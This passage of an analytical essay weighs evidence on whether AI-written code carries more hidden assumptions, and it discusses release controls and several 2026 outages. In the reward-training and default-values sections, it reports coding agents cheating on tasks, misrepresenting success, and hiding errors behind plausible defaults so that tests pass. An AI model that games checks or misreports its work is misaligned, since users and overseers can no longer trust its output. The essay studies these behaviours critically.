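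## Whether AI authorship adds to the problem

Ariane's software and Bentley's binary search both contained hidden assumptions, and people wrote them long before language models existed. AI authorship makes the problem worse only if wrong assumptions become more common, harder to notice or more harmful when they fail. The main reasons to expect this are that models tend to repeat the most common patterns in their training code, that training rewards them for passing tests, and that the model that writes a program often writes its tests too.

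### Repeating the commonest patterns

A language model learns to continue text the way similar texts usually continue. When a request leaves a choice open, the model therefore tends to choose what most programmers chose in similar code. That choice is usually sensible, but it goes wrong when conditions are unusual.

Such repetition can change how failures are distributed without changing their average number. Suppose ten programs depend on the same open question, and an author gets it wrong one time in ten. If ten people write the programs independently, one program is wrong on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If a single model writes all ten and always answers the question the same way, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. A comparison of average bug rates would show no difference between the two cases.

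There is some evidence that models repeat themselves. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java by people and three models, and found the models' code simpler and more repetitive. The 25 identical password errors that SWE-ABS exposed and the 104 package names that five models all invented are more direct evidence, because separate agents or models made the same mistake. None of this proves that common patterns in the training data cause the repetition. To show that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different code and compare their assumptions.

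Models also repeat code within a program. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, published in January 2026. One pattern is duplicated code. For example, an agent wrote the same connection settings into two functions, so anyone who changes the access key has to find both. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also found that other files reuse likely AI-generated code less than matched human code. An assumption that appears in several places is harder to correct because someone may miss a copy.

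### Rewards for passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce solutions like those that scored well in training. If the score depends only on tests and no test includes an empty list, a program that fails on empty lists can earn the same reward as one that handles them. SWE-ABS rejected about a fifth of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests. If the tests used in training are equally weak, up to a fifth of the rewards for passing may go to incorrect code.

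Such training might also encourage models to satisfy a check without doing the task. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates among 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Each variant of a scenario ran five times, so if each scenario had one variant, 0.8% is one run out of 125.

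Other measurements vary just as widely. In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests is accepted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in only about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The three sources count different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

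These rates are weak evidence about the effect of training because none of the three sources compares the same model before and after training on tests. Nearly all leading coding models probably receive such training, so the wide range in Gray Swan's results suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable. Also, most hidden assumptions don't involve cheating. For example, code that wrongly assumes a list is never empty can pass tests that don't include an empty list.

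### Errors hidden behind default values

A program can also keep running by hiding its errors. In one of DAPLab's examples, an agent gave a diary application a button meant to summarize the day's entry. The agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the service that writes the summaries, so the call failed and the user saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary. A test that checks only whether some text appears would pass.

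In another example, the summary failed and the code recorded the error only in the developer console, so the user saw "Generating…" indefinitely. DAPLab concludes that agents "prioritize runnable code over correctness" and repeatedly suppress errors that they should report.

Training that rewards passing tests would be expected to produce this pattern. A program that crashes fails any test that reaches the crash, while one that returns a plausible default may pass. But DAPLab did not investigate the cause, and it did not have people build the same applications without AI. Its list therefore shows what kinds of errors occur, but not whether AI tools make them more often than human programmers, who also write code that ignores errors. The tools it tested date from November 2025.

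Default values are sometimes appropriate. A weather application that cannot reach its forecast service may reasonably show yesterday's forecast, as long as it labels the forecast as old. A tester can check for harmful defaults by making the service fail on purpose and seeing whether the user gets an accurate message.

### Tests that record the code's mistakes

When a model derives a test from existing code, the expected answer may be whatever the code returns, right or wrong. Another of DAPLab's examples shows how this can happen. A shop takes 10% off the whole order if it comes to more than $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40:

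| Order | Correct total | Total the code returns | Expected total in a test derived from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at $50 | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Items at $30 and $20 | $45 | $50 | $50 |
| Items at $50 and $10 | $54 | $55 | $55 |

All three tests pass, but two of them have the wrong total as the expected result. If someone later corrects the code, those two tests will fail, and an agent told to make every test pass may put the mistake back. Such tests are useful for a port like Bun's, where the old program defines the right answer. In new software, they only show that the code still does what it did before.

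Deriving the tests from the request prevents this copying, but it doesn't make them independent of the code. A model that misreads the discount rule when writing the code may misread it the same way when writing the tests and set $50 as the expected result for the second order.

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example of code misleading a model. Tambon and Papadakis gave a model the rules of a coin game and a program for predicting the winner, and asked whether the program was correct. For one input, the program outputs Bob, but under the rules Alice moves first and should win. The model followed the code, also answered Bob, and judged the program correct.

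Their method, TRAILS, hides the code from the model that judges it. A model first uses the specification to work out different situations the program should handle and writes inputs for each. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs. It then gives a model only the specification, an input and the resulting output, and the model decides whether the output is right. If too many outputs look wrong, TRAILS rejects the program. This exposed the error in the coin game.

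Tambon and Papadakis compared TRAILS with showing a model only the code and the specification. They scored both methods by a correlation that is 1 for perfect judgments and about 0 for guessing. On one set of programming-contest problems, TRAILS raised the score of the small model Qwen3-Coder from 0.186 to 0.259. This 39% gain was the largest relative improvement in the study, but 0.259 is still a poor score. On easier problems, TRAILS raised another small model's score from 0.464 to 0.606.

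Hiding the code may not explain the whole improvement, because TRAILS also runs the program on several inputs and used about 12 to 22 times as much text per task as the simpler method. TRAILS can also miss a bug whose only symptom is a crash, because it discards any input that crashes the program in case that input might be invalid. All the models in the study were small and open, and stronger ones may be less easily misled by code.

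### How well agents' tests judge patches

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment from October led by researchers at Baidu, measured how well agents write tests for real software. The researchers collected 619 tasks in ten programming languages. Each task has a problem report, the faulty program, the developers' fix and patches by other agents, about 45 of them correct and 89 incorrect. The patches total 82,579. An agent reads the report and writes tests, which the researchers run on all of these versions of the program.

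Good tests should fail on the faulty program, pass on the developers' fix, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. The table shows how three leading configurations did:

| Model | Tells the faulty program from the fix | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
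| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |

The best of 12 configurations classified every patch correctly on only 57 of the 619 tasks. Its tests rejected most incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. An agent that relies on such tests may discard a correct solution and keep changing the code until it fits an assumption in the tests.

The missed errors are also concentrated in certain tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol's tests had caught each incorrect patch independently with a probability of 88.6%, they would have caught all 89 in about 0.002% of tasks. They actually caught all of them in 47.7% of tasks and missed about 22% on average in the rest. A plausible explanation is that many patches share a flaw, as the 25 password patches did.

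One task concerns a bug that stopped the Caddy web server from starting when a certain setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch that the project's official tests reject. The agent's tests also required an error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The problem report mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so each set of tests relied on its own assumption.

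The 9.2% figure is pessimistic because Lu and colleagues count any disagreement with the official tests as the agent's error. They removed tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too specific, but the Caddy task remained. They also left out tasks that were easy for most models and counted inconclusive test runs against the agent.

The study does not settle whether the same model should write both code and tests. The agents wrote their tests without seeing the patches, so they could not copy the patches' mistakes. Lu and colleagues also did not ask people to write tests for comparison. Human programmers who test only their own code can repeat a misunderstanding too, but on many teams a colleague reviews the work. With an agent, the code and tests may be finished before anyone else has looked at the request.

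### Reversals and bugs in real projects

If AI authorship made code worse overall, projects should have to undo or repair AI-written changes more often. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tested this on pull requests, which are changes that a person or an agent proposes to a project. Kraishan, who works at Texas Tech University, followed pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days after open-source projects had accepted them:

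| Author | Accepted pull requests | Reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Codex did clearly better than people and Devin clearly worse. The other differences could be chance.

An overall figure for "AI code" would be misleading because Codex wrote three-quarters of the five agents' pull requests. The reversal rate for all five is 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex it is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

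Kraishan's methods also weaken the comparison. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but at least 58% of the agents' pull requests in the table came from other projects. Kraishan identified reversals by looking for later changes to the same file whose descriptions mention undoing something, but in a frequently edited file, such a change may have undone someone else's work.

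Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched the two groups more closely by comparing 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from the same Python projects and periods. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Both studies draw on the same public collection of agents' pull requests, so they are not fully independent.

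Counts of possible defects in the code don't clearly favour human or AI authorship either. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic analysers on code by people and several models. The human Python code produced 429,247 warnings, more than ChatGPT's or DeepSeek-Coder's but fewer than Qwen's. Nearly half of the human warnings came from one rule, which forbids using parts of a program that its author has marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose, and without it the human total is about the same as ChatGPT's. Such analysers also can't detect code that misapplies a discount the shop wanted on the whole order.

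The best design is a randomized trial, because chance decides who uses AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), some developers extended a Java program with an AI assistant and others without one, and different developers then changed the resulting code by hand. The trial found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was slower or faster to change. The first developer's skill in Java had a stronger effect on the quality of the final code than the use of AI did. The instructions were deliberately vague, and participants interpreted them differently, so people also fill gaps in a request with their own assumptions. But the trial covered early assistants working with a person, and today's agents do much more on their own.

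Figures from companies that sell software tools or AI are often less favourable. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) cites an analysis by GitClear, a code analysis company, that found an eightfold increase in duplicated code blocks between 2020 and 2024. It also cites a Google report that associates a 25% rise in AI use with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases. Both figures justify further investigation, but neither compares AI-written changes with similar human ones.

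### What these comparisons cannot separate

People decide which tasks to give an agent, and they tend to choose easy ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly do repetitive, well-structured work. Correcting documentation seldom depends on how a database saves its changes, so a low bug rate for agents may partly reflect their tasks. The type of work researchers see also depends on how they search for it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) report in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* that agents that submit pull requests mostly appear to add features, while agents that work in a developer's editor mostly appear to do maintenance. A search of pull requests alone misses 79% of the projects in which they detected Claude Code from its commits (saved changes).

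Some of the code labelled human is probably AI-written, since many AI tools leave no trace in a project's history. This makes any real difference between AI and human code look smaller. Suppose 15% of AI-written changes and 10% of human-written changes cause problems, but AI wrote 40% of the changes labelled human. The problem rate for changes labelled human is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%, so the apparent gap is three percentage points instead of five.

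People who use AI may submit more bug fixes because they make more changes of every kind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI, and compared changes by the same developer in the same month. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the extra fixes are not evidence of worse code. But the researchers could not tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change.

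Second, a lower error rate can still mean more errors. If AI halves the share of changes that are faulty but a team makes three times as many changes overall, the number of faulty changes rises by 50%. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits they could attribute to agents rose from about 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 a month by mid-2025. The later data covers more projects, and some of these commits replaced human work, so the total amount of new code grew by less than this suggests.

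Review effort can distort the results in either direction. Less review lets more faults into a project, but people also notice fewer of them later and so reverse fewer changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations and found that human review generally declines as signs of automation increase. The gap in review between AI and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally instead of each change, so a few very productive contributors may account for much of it.

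None of these comparisons measures hidden assumptions directly. Reversals and bug fixes reflect only problems that somebody noticed, and Kraishan stopped counting after 90 days. A change that slows down a clinic's booking system in its third year, or makes a shop refund a customer twice after a rare crash, still counts as a success. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that existing studies focus on short-term measures, so the long-term effects of AI-generated code on maintenance are still poorly understood.

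### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

The comparisons of real projects are too old to show whether AI authorship adds to the problem. The pull requests studied by Kraishan end in July 2025 and those studied by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues end in November 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Better models make some kinds of assumption less often, as the crash tests of database code showed.

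Their tests have improved less clearly. In SWEPatchTest, tests written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones. Tests written by the newer Opus 5 rejected more incorrect patches (85.9%) but accepted fewer correct ones (66.8%).

Different training may help with this. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, chosen partly for how well the tests separated correct from incorrect patches. After training, the model got every verdict right on 3.9% of tasks, up from 1.3%, and solved 71.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 67.5%. Rewarding a model for tests that other people's correct code can pass is therefore at least feasible, although 3.9% is still very low.

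Cheating rates do not fall steadily with newer models either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month as Neon, cheated in 18.6%.

Kraishan has published the software behind the reversal study, so others could repeat it with newer agents. Finding a human baseline will be harder, because AI commits can be hard to identify. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but the usual method, searching for its official account, finds only 3.3% of them.

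## Failures in deployment and the view that release controls must catch them

Every reversal Kraishan counted undid a change the project had accepted. People who rely on release controls expect this to keep happening. In their view, tests, proofs and clarifying questions can reduce wrong assumptions in a program but never show that none are left, so a team has to plan for the rest. They think the team should have someone review each change, release it to a few users first, watch what happens, and be able to undo it quickly.

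These controls can limit the damage even if nobody knows which assumption is wrong. In the earlier example, the tests missed 2% of real use. Suppose the program fails on that whole 2% and handles 10 million requests a day. If everyone gets the new version and the team takes a day to undo it, 200,000 requests fail. If 1% of users get it and the team undoes it in an hour, about 83 fail.

The calculation assumes that the fault appears immediately, that it affects a few users as readily as all of them, that somebody notices it, and that reverting the change also reverses the harm. Real faults often violate at least one of these assumptions.

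### Review and sign-off

A reviewer can reject a change before release. The best reason to ask a senior engineer to review it is that they may know facts about the surrounding systems that aren't in the request or the code, such as which database mode another team uses. A reviewer without that knowledge can easily approve a block that looks like a transaction but isn't one.

Reviewers also need time. The developer mentioned earlier produced as much as 20,000 lines a week with coding agents, which would take a colleague who reads 400 lines an hour 50 hours to review. And a reviewer may see too little of the system to judge the change. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, says in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) that the person who approves an AI-recommended security fix sees the recommendation but not the systems it touches. Even a very experienced engineer can add little to the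 review without seeing those systems.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a *gradual release*, perhaps 1% of users get the new version at first, then 10%, and finally everyone. This works well for faults that a single request can trigger. If one request in 10,000 crashes the program, a 1% release of the service above handles 100,000 requests on its first day and crashes about ten times. The chance of seeing no crash that day is about 1 in 22,000.

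It works much less well for faults that need full load. Suppose a shop's database accepts at most 500 connections at once. At the busiest time of day the old version of the shop's website needs 100 connections, while the new version would need 1,000 because it opens a separate one for every item on a page:

| Users on the new version | Connections at the busiest time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | Works |
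| 10% | 190 | Works |
| 40% | 460 | Works |
| 50% | 550 | Fails, for users of both versions |

A team that watches only for errors sees none until almost half the users have the new version. It could spot the problem on the first day if it had also thought to measure connections, because nine extra connections from 1% of users imply about 900 from all of them.

Another option is to put the new version on 1% of the *servers* and give each its usual share of the traffic. This exposes faults that depend on the load on one server, but not faults in something all the servers share, like this database. Neither method shows how the code behaves under conditions that don't occur during the release, such as the Christmas rush if the release is in May.

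### Monitoring and reversal

Monitoring means measuring a program while people use it and alerting someone if the measurements look wrong. Crashes and slow responses are easy to measure, but wrong answers are harder. The charity's website reports no error when it loses a donation, and neither does the refund function when it pays twice. To detect the lost donation, a monitor would have to check regularly that the balance equals the sum of the donations. This check applies the kind of rule used in property-based testing to live data, and someone has to think of the rule first.

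Once a team knows about a fault, it can restore the previous version, called a *rollback*, or use a *feature flag*, a switch that turns off one part of the program without a new release. Both work best on recent changes. After a few months, other code may depend on the faulty part, and the previous version may lack security fixes the team needs. A rollback restores only the code, so the customer still has the second refund, and the shop has to find every such case and ask for the money back.

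### Amazon's outages in early 2026

In early March 2026, many customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's shopping site and app. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 people reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed a software deployment.

The *Financial Times* then saw a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers, which Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one did widespread damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and also named new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly announced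 in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputed much of this, telling Rogelberg that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that there was no such sign-off requirement. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* still treats the extra senior reviews as fact. The email is internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it set a rule, proposed one or described something narrower.

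The note and Amazon's reply are easier to reconcile on the role of AI. Amazon connects one incident with AI, and Wharton quotes the company as saying that an engineer in that incident followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". An engineer who acts on an agent's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the agent wrote none of the code. The note also covered several months, while the reply covered the incidents discussed at the meeting. But Amazon makes AI coding tools itself and has an interest in showing that they were not at fault, and neither the note nor the reply goes through the incidents one by one.

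The wiki incident does involve an implicit assumption, that the wiki described the current system, and a senior engineer might have known that it was out of date. But a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered this change, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had mentioned asking an agent. Wharton recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources, which addresses the assumption more directly because an engineer who sees that the advice relies on a page last edited three years ago has a reason to check it.

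### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

The November outage of Microsoft 365, which includes email, chat and office software, lasted almost 24 hours, and nearly every control described above failed to stop it. In its final post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows on the gateway servers, which pass users' connections to the email service Exchange Online. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online uses, not the standard version of Windows.

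The bug arrived in July, in an update meant to fix an earlier problem. According to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had tested it under load, but only on older, weaker machines. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) points out that the test traffic also differed from real traffic.

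The weaker machines mattered because the defect involved a *lock*, which lets only one part of a program at a time use some shared data while the other parts wait. Programmers use locks to prevent errors like the lost donation. Suppose each request holds a lock for 10 microseconds. The lock can then serve at most 100,000 requests a second. If each processor core produces 5,000 requests a second, a server with 64 cores produces 320,000, and the queue grows until the server stops responding. A server with 16 cores produces only 80,000 and keeps up, so even a year of testing on it would not expose the problem.

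The outage itself went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage | Teams, the chat service, moves its traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, and single servers begin to fail in some regions |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Email stops working for many users, and engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| Less than two hours later | More than 80% of the gateway servers no longer respond |
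| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that the servers are overloaded because others are missing, not because traffic has grown |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start installing an update that restores the old code |
| 14:17 | Email in the browser works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | The disruption ends |

365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which follows the final report, adds that Microsoft declared the incident resolved only at 04:15 on 14 November, after clearing the backlog of email.

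### Three ordinary conditions at once

Microsoft names three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the Teams traffic had moved, and use in North America was at its peak. Even together, they were within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

Such a defect can stay hidden throughout a gradual release. Suppose it appears only when three independent conditions, each present 5% of the time, occur together. They overlap 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of the time, or about 1.1 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If each overlap lasts about an hour, a four-week gradual release has only about an 8% chance of including one.

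Real conditions are often correlated. If two of the three always occurred together, the overlap of all three would rise to 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. The fault would then do more damage, but the team would also be more likely to find it during the release.

Engineers can create a rare combination of conditions on purpose. For example, they can switch off some servers and redirect traffic at a busy time in one region, while everyone who could undo it is at work. Wharton recommends simulating outages before deployment for similar reasons. One such exercise can expose a fault that years of normal use might not. But with 20 conditions that might matter, there are 1,140 ways to choose three. Trying them all would take over three years at one exercise a day, so someone still has to guess which combinations are dangerous.

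### How the controls made things worse

When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to servers that still worked. This is sensible if a server fails for reasons of its own, such as a broken disk. Here the other servers had the same defect. Suppose there are 100 servers, each carries 100 units of traffic at an ordinary peak, and the defect makes a server lock up above 125:

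| Situation at the peak | Working servers | Traffic per server |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 100 |
| Teams adds 5% more traffic | 100 | 105 |
| Maintenance takes out 14 servers | 86 | 116 |
| Both | 86 | 122 |
| Both, and three more servers fail | 83 | 127 |

In the last row, every remaining server is over the limit, and each one that fails pushes more traffic onto the others. Only the 14% figure comes from the actual outage, when nearly that much capacity was missing. Ariane 5's identical backup unit had the same weakness.

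The barriers between regions did not stop the failure from spreading either. According to Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage* (2026), the final report concluded that the regional failure zones were too large and that the network's design allowed a failure to spread from one region to the next.

In *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Constantin (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, who explained that neither rollback nor feature flags could quickly remove the defect because it had been there for months. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Before that update, restarting servers didn't help because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. The engineers eventually brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific.

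The outage is strong evidence for the premise of the fourth view, since testing and a careful release both missed the defect. It gives less support to the remedies, because the controls also relied on assumptions: that a fault will appear during the release, that the neighbouring servers are healthy, and that the change to undo is recent. Smaller and properly separated failure zones look like the most promising improvement. With ten truly independent zones, a failure in one affects about a tenth of the users, whatever the cause.

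Information Age reports that Microsoft now aims to resolve such problems within an hour and plans to have AI agents help engineers find causes. Before the outage, Jason Henderson, the executive in charge of this work, had complained that Microsoft 365 patches took too long to reach the whole world. Gradual release also has this drawback, since it delays repairs as much as faults.

### Whether AI had a part in it

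Microsoft ruled out AI from the start. Its 13 November statement, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, called the outage a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". The final report also ruled out AI tools as a cause. The outage is therefore an example of code that AI didn't write failing outside its tested conditions, so such failures need no special explanation when AI did write the code.

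Microsoft later revised the rest of its 13 November statement, which had blamed a problem during a network capacity upgrade. In its preliminary report two days later, it blamed the July update and said that an unrelated issue had taken the 14% of capacity out of service. In the final report, five days after that, it attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance. Microsoft knew its own systems and had good reason to investigate, yet its explanation still changed within a week, so first reports about any outage, including those that blame AI, deserve some caution.

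### The other outages of November 2026

In the same week as Microsoft's outage, US aviation authorities halted flights nationwide, customers of several large banks had trouble using their accounts, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages were caused by hurried fixes for security flaws that AI models had found. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team separately told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. Administration officials say the outages were not connected to one another.

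The explanation is plausible because the number of fixes has grown so fast. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose an organisation has to install every fix, and each has a one in a thousand chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. With 170 fixes, the chance of at least one outage that month is about 16%, and with 1,400 it is about 75%. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

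The large number of fixes also leaves less time for gradual release. While a bank tries out a fix on a few machines, attackers can still use the flaw on the others. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot always test every update fully. He compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as the underlying problems disappear.

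None of this is evidence about AI-written code. The reports cover who found the flaws but do not identify who wrote the fixes. Some of the coverage mentioned "AI-driven patches", which could mean patches AI wrote or patches people wrote because AI had found a flaw. The Microsoft outage does not fit the pattern either, since the faulty update was over three months old and had gone out gradually.

### A survey that links AI to outages

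An October 2026 survey published by the debugging company Undo seems to connect AI coding tools with failures in deployment. In it, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of these tools in the last six months. Undo questioned 300 senior leaders in July and August. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the survey.

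With 300 answers, chance alone would shift the figure by only about four percentage points either way. The choice of respondents matters more, because all of them worked at large US or UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases, where incidents are common and a single change can affect many other systems. The result therefore doesn't apply to software companies in general. Undo also sells debugging tools, so it benefits from alarming answers. This may have influenced which questions it asked, though it is no reason to think the answers are false.

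The question's wording is a bigger problem. "Linked to its use of AI-coding tools" would include Amazon's engineer and the outdated wiki, so the article's headline, that AI code *causes* outages, goes further than the question did. A single such incident was also enough for a yes. Suppose AI has a part in 40% of a company's changes, and these are exactly as reliable as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. With ten incidents it is over 99%. One might therefore expect a figure of 81% even if AI made no difference.

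Other answers are more informative about release controls. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. If that is even roughly right, review often falls short of what the fourth view requires. And 93% said an AI hallucination (a false statement by a model) had led to a wrong diagnosis of an incident's cause. Companies that let AI investigate their outages, as Microsoft plans to, will need people to check the AI's conclusions.

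### What incident reports would have to record

Bun has the clearest examples of an identified assumption failing in code known to be written by an AI system, such as the check that disappeared from release builds. The damage was small compared with an email outage, but the cause is clear because one model had translated the whole program, the old version showed what the code should have done, and Sumner published the details. Most companies' incidents meet none of these conditions.

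To show whether an assumption in AI-written code caused a loss, an incident report would have to record at least the following:

- **Who wrote the faulty lines.** The report should name the model and its version, include the request, and show what people changed afterwards. Developers have to save this when they write the code, since a fault may stay hidden for months.
- **What else AI did.** A model can write code, give advice, find a flaw or carry out the deployment. The phrase "AI-assisted" covers all of these, which is why Amazon's note and its reply are so hard to compare.
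- **Which assumption failed.** "A software deployment" is too vague. The report should state the condition the code relied on, what changed, and whether the request had mentioned that condition. If it had, the code disobeyed an instruction, which is a different problem from an implicit assumption.
- **What the checks covered.** This includes the hardware, data and load in the tests, and what the reviewer could see. Microsoft's reports did this well for the load tests, and outsiders can understand the failure largely for that reason.

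Even perfect incident reports would not show whether AI-written code is riskier, because that also depends on how many changes caused no trouble. Suppose a company has 30 incidents from AI-written changes and 20 from human ones. If it released 6,000 AI-written changes and 2,000 human ones, the rates are 0.5% and 1%, so the AI-written changes caused incidents half as often. The comparison is fair only if the changes were similar in size and risk, and companies seldom publish such figures.

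An investigator could also test whether a person would have made the same assumption by giving the original request, without mentioning the incident, to several programmers who know the system. If most of them write code with the same fault, the request was probably the main problem. If nearly all of them avoid it, or ask about the missing condition before they start, there is much stronger evidence that the model was at fault.
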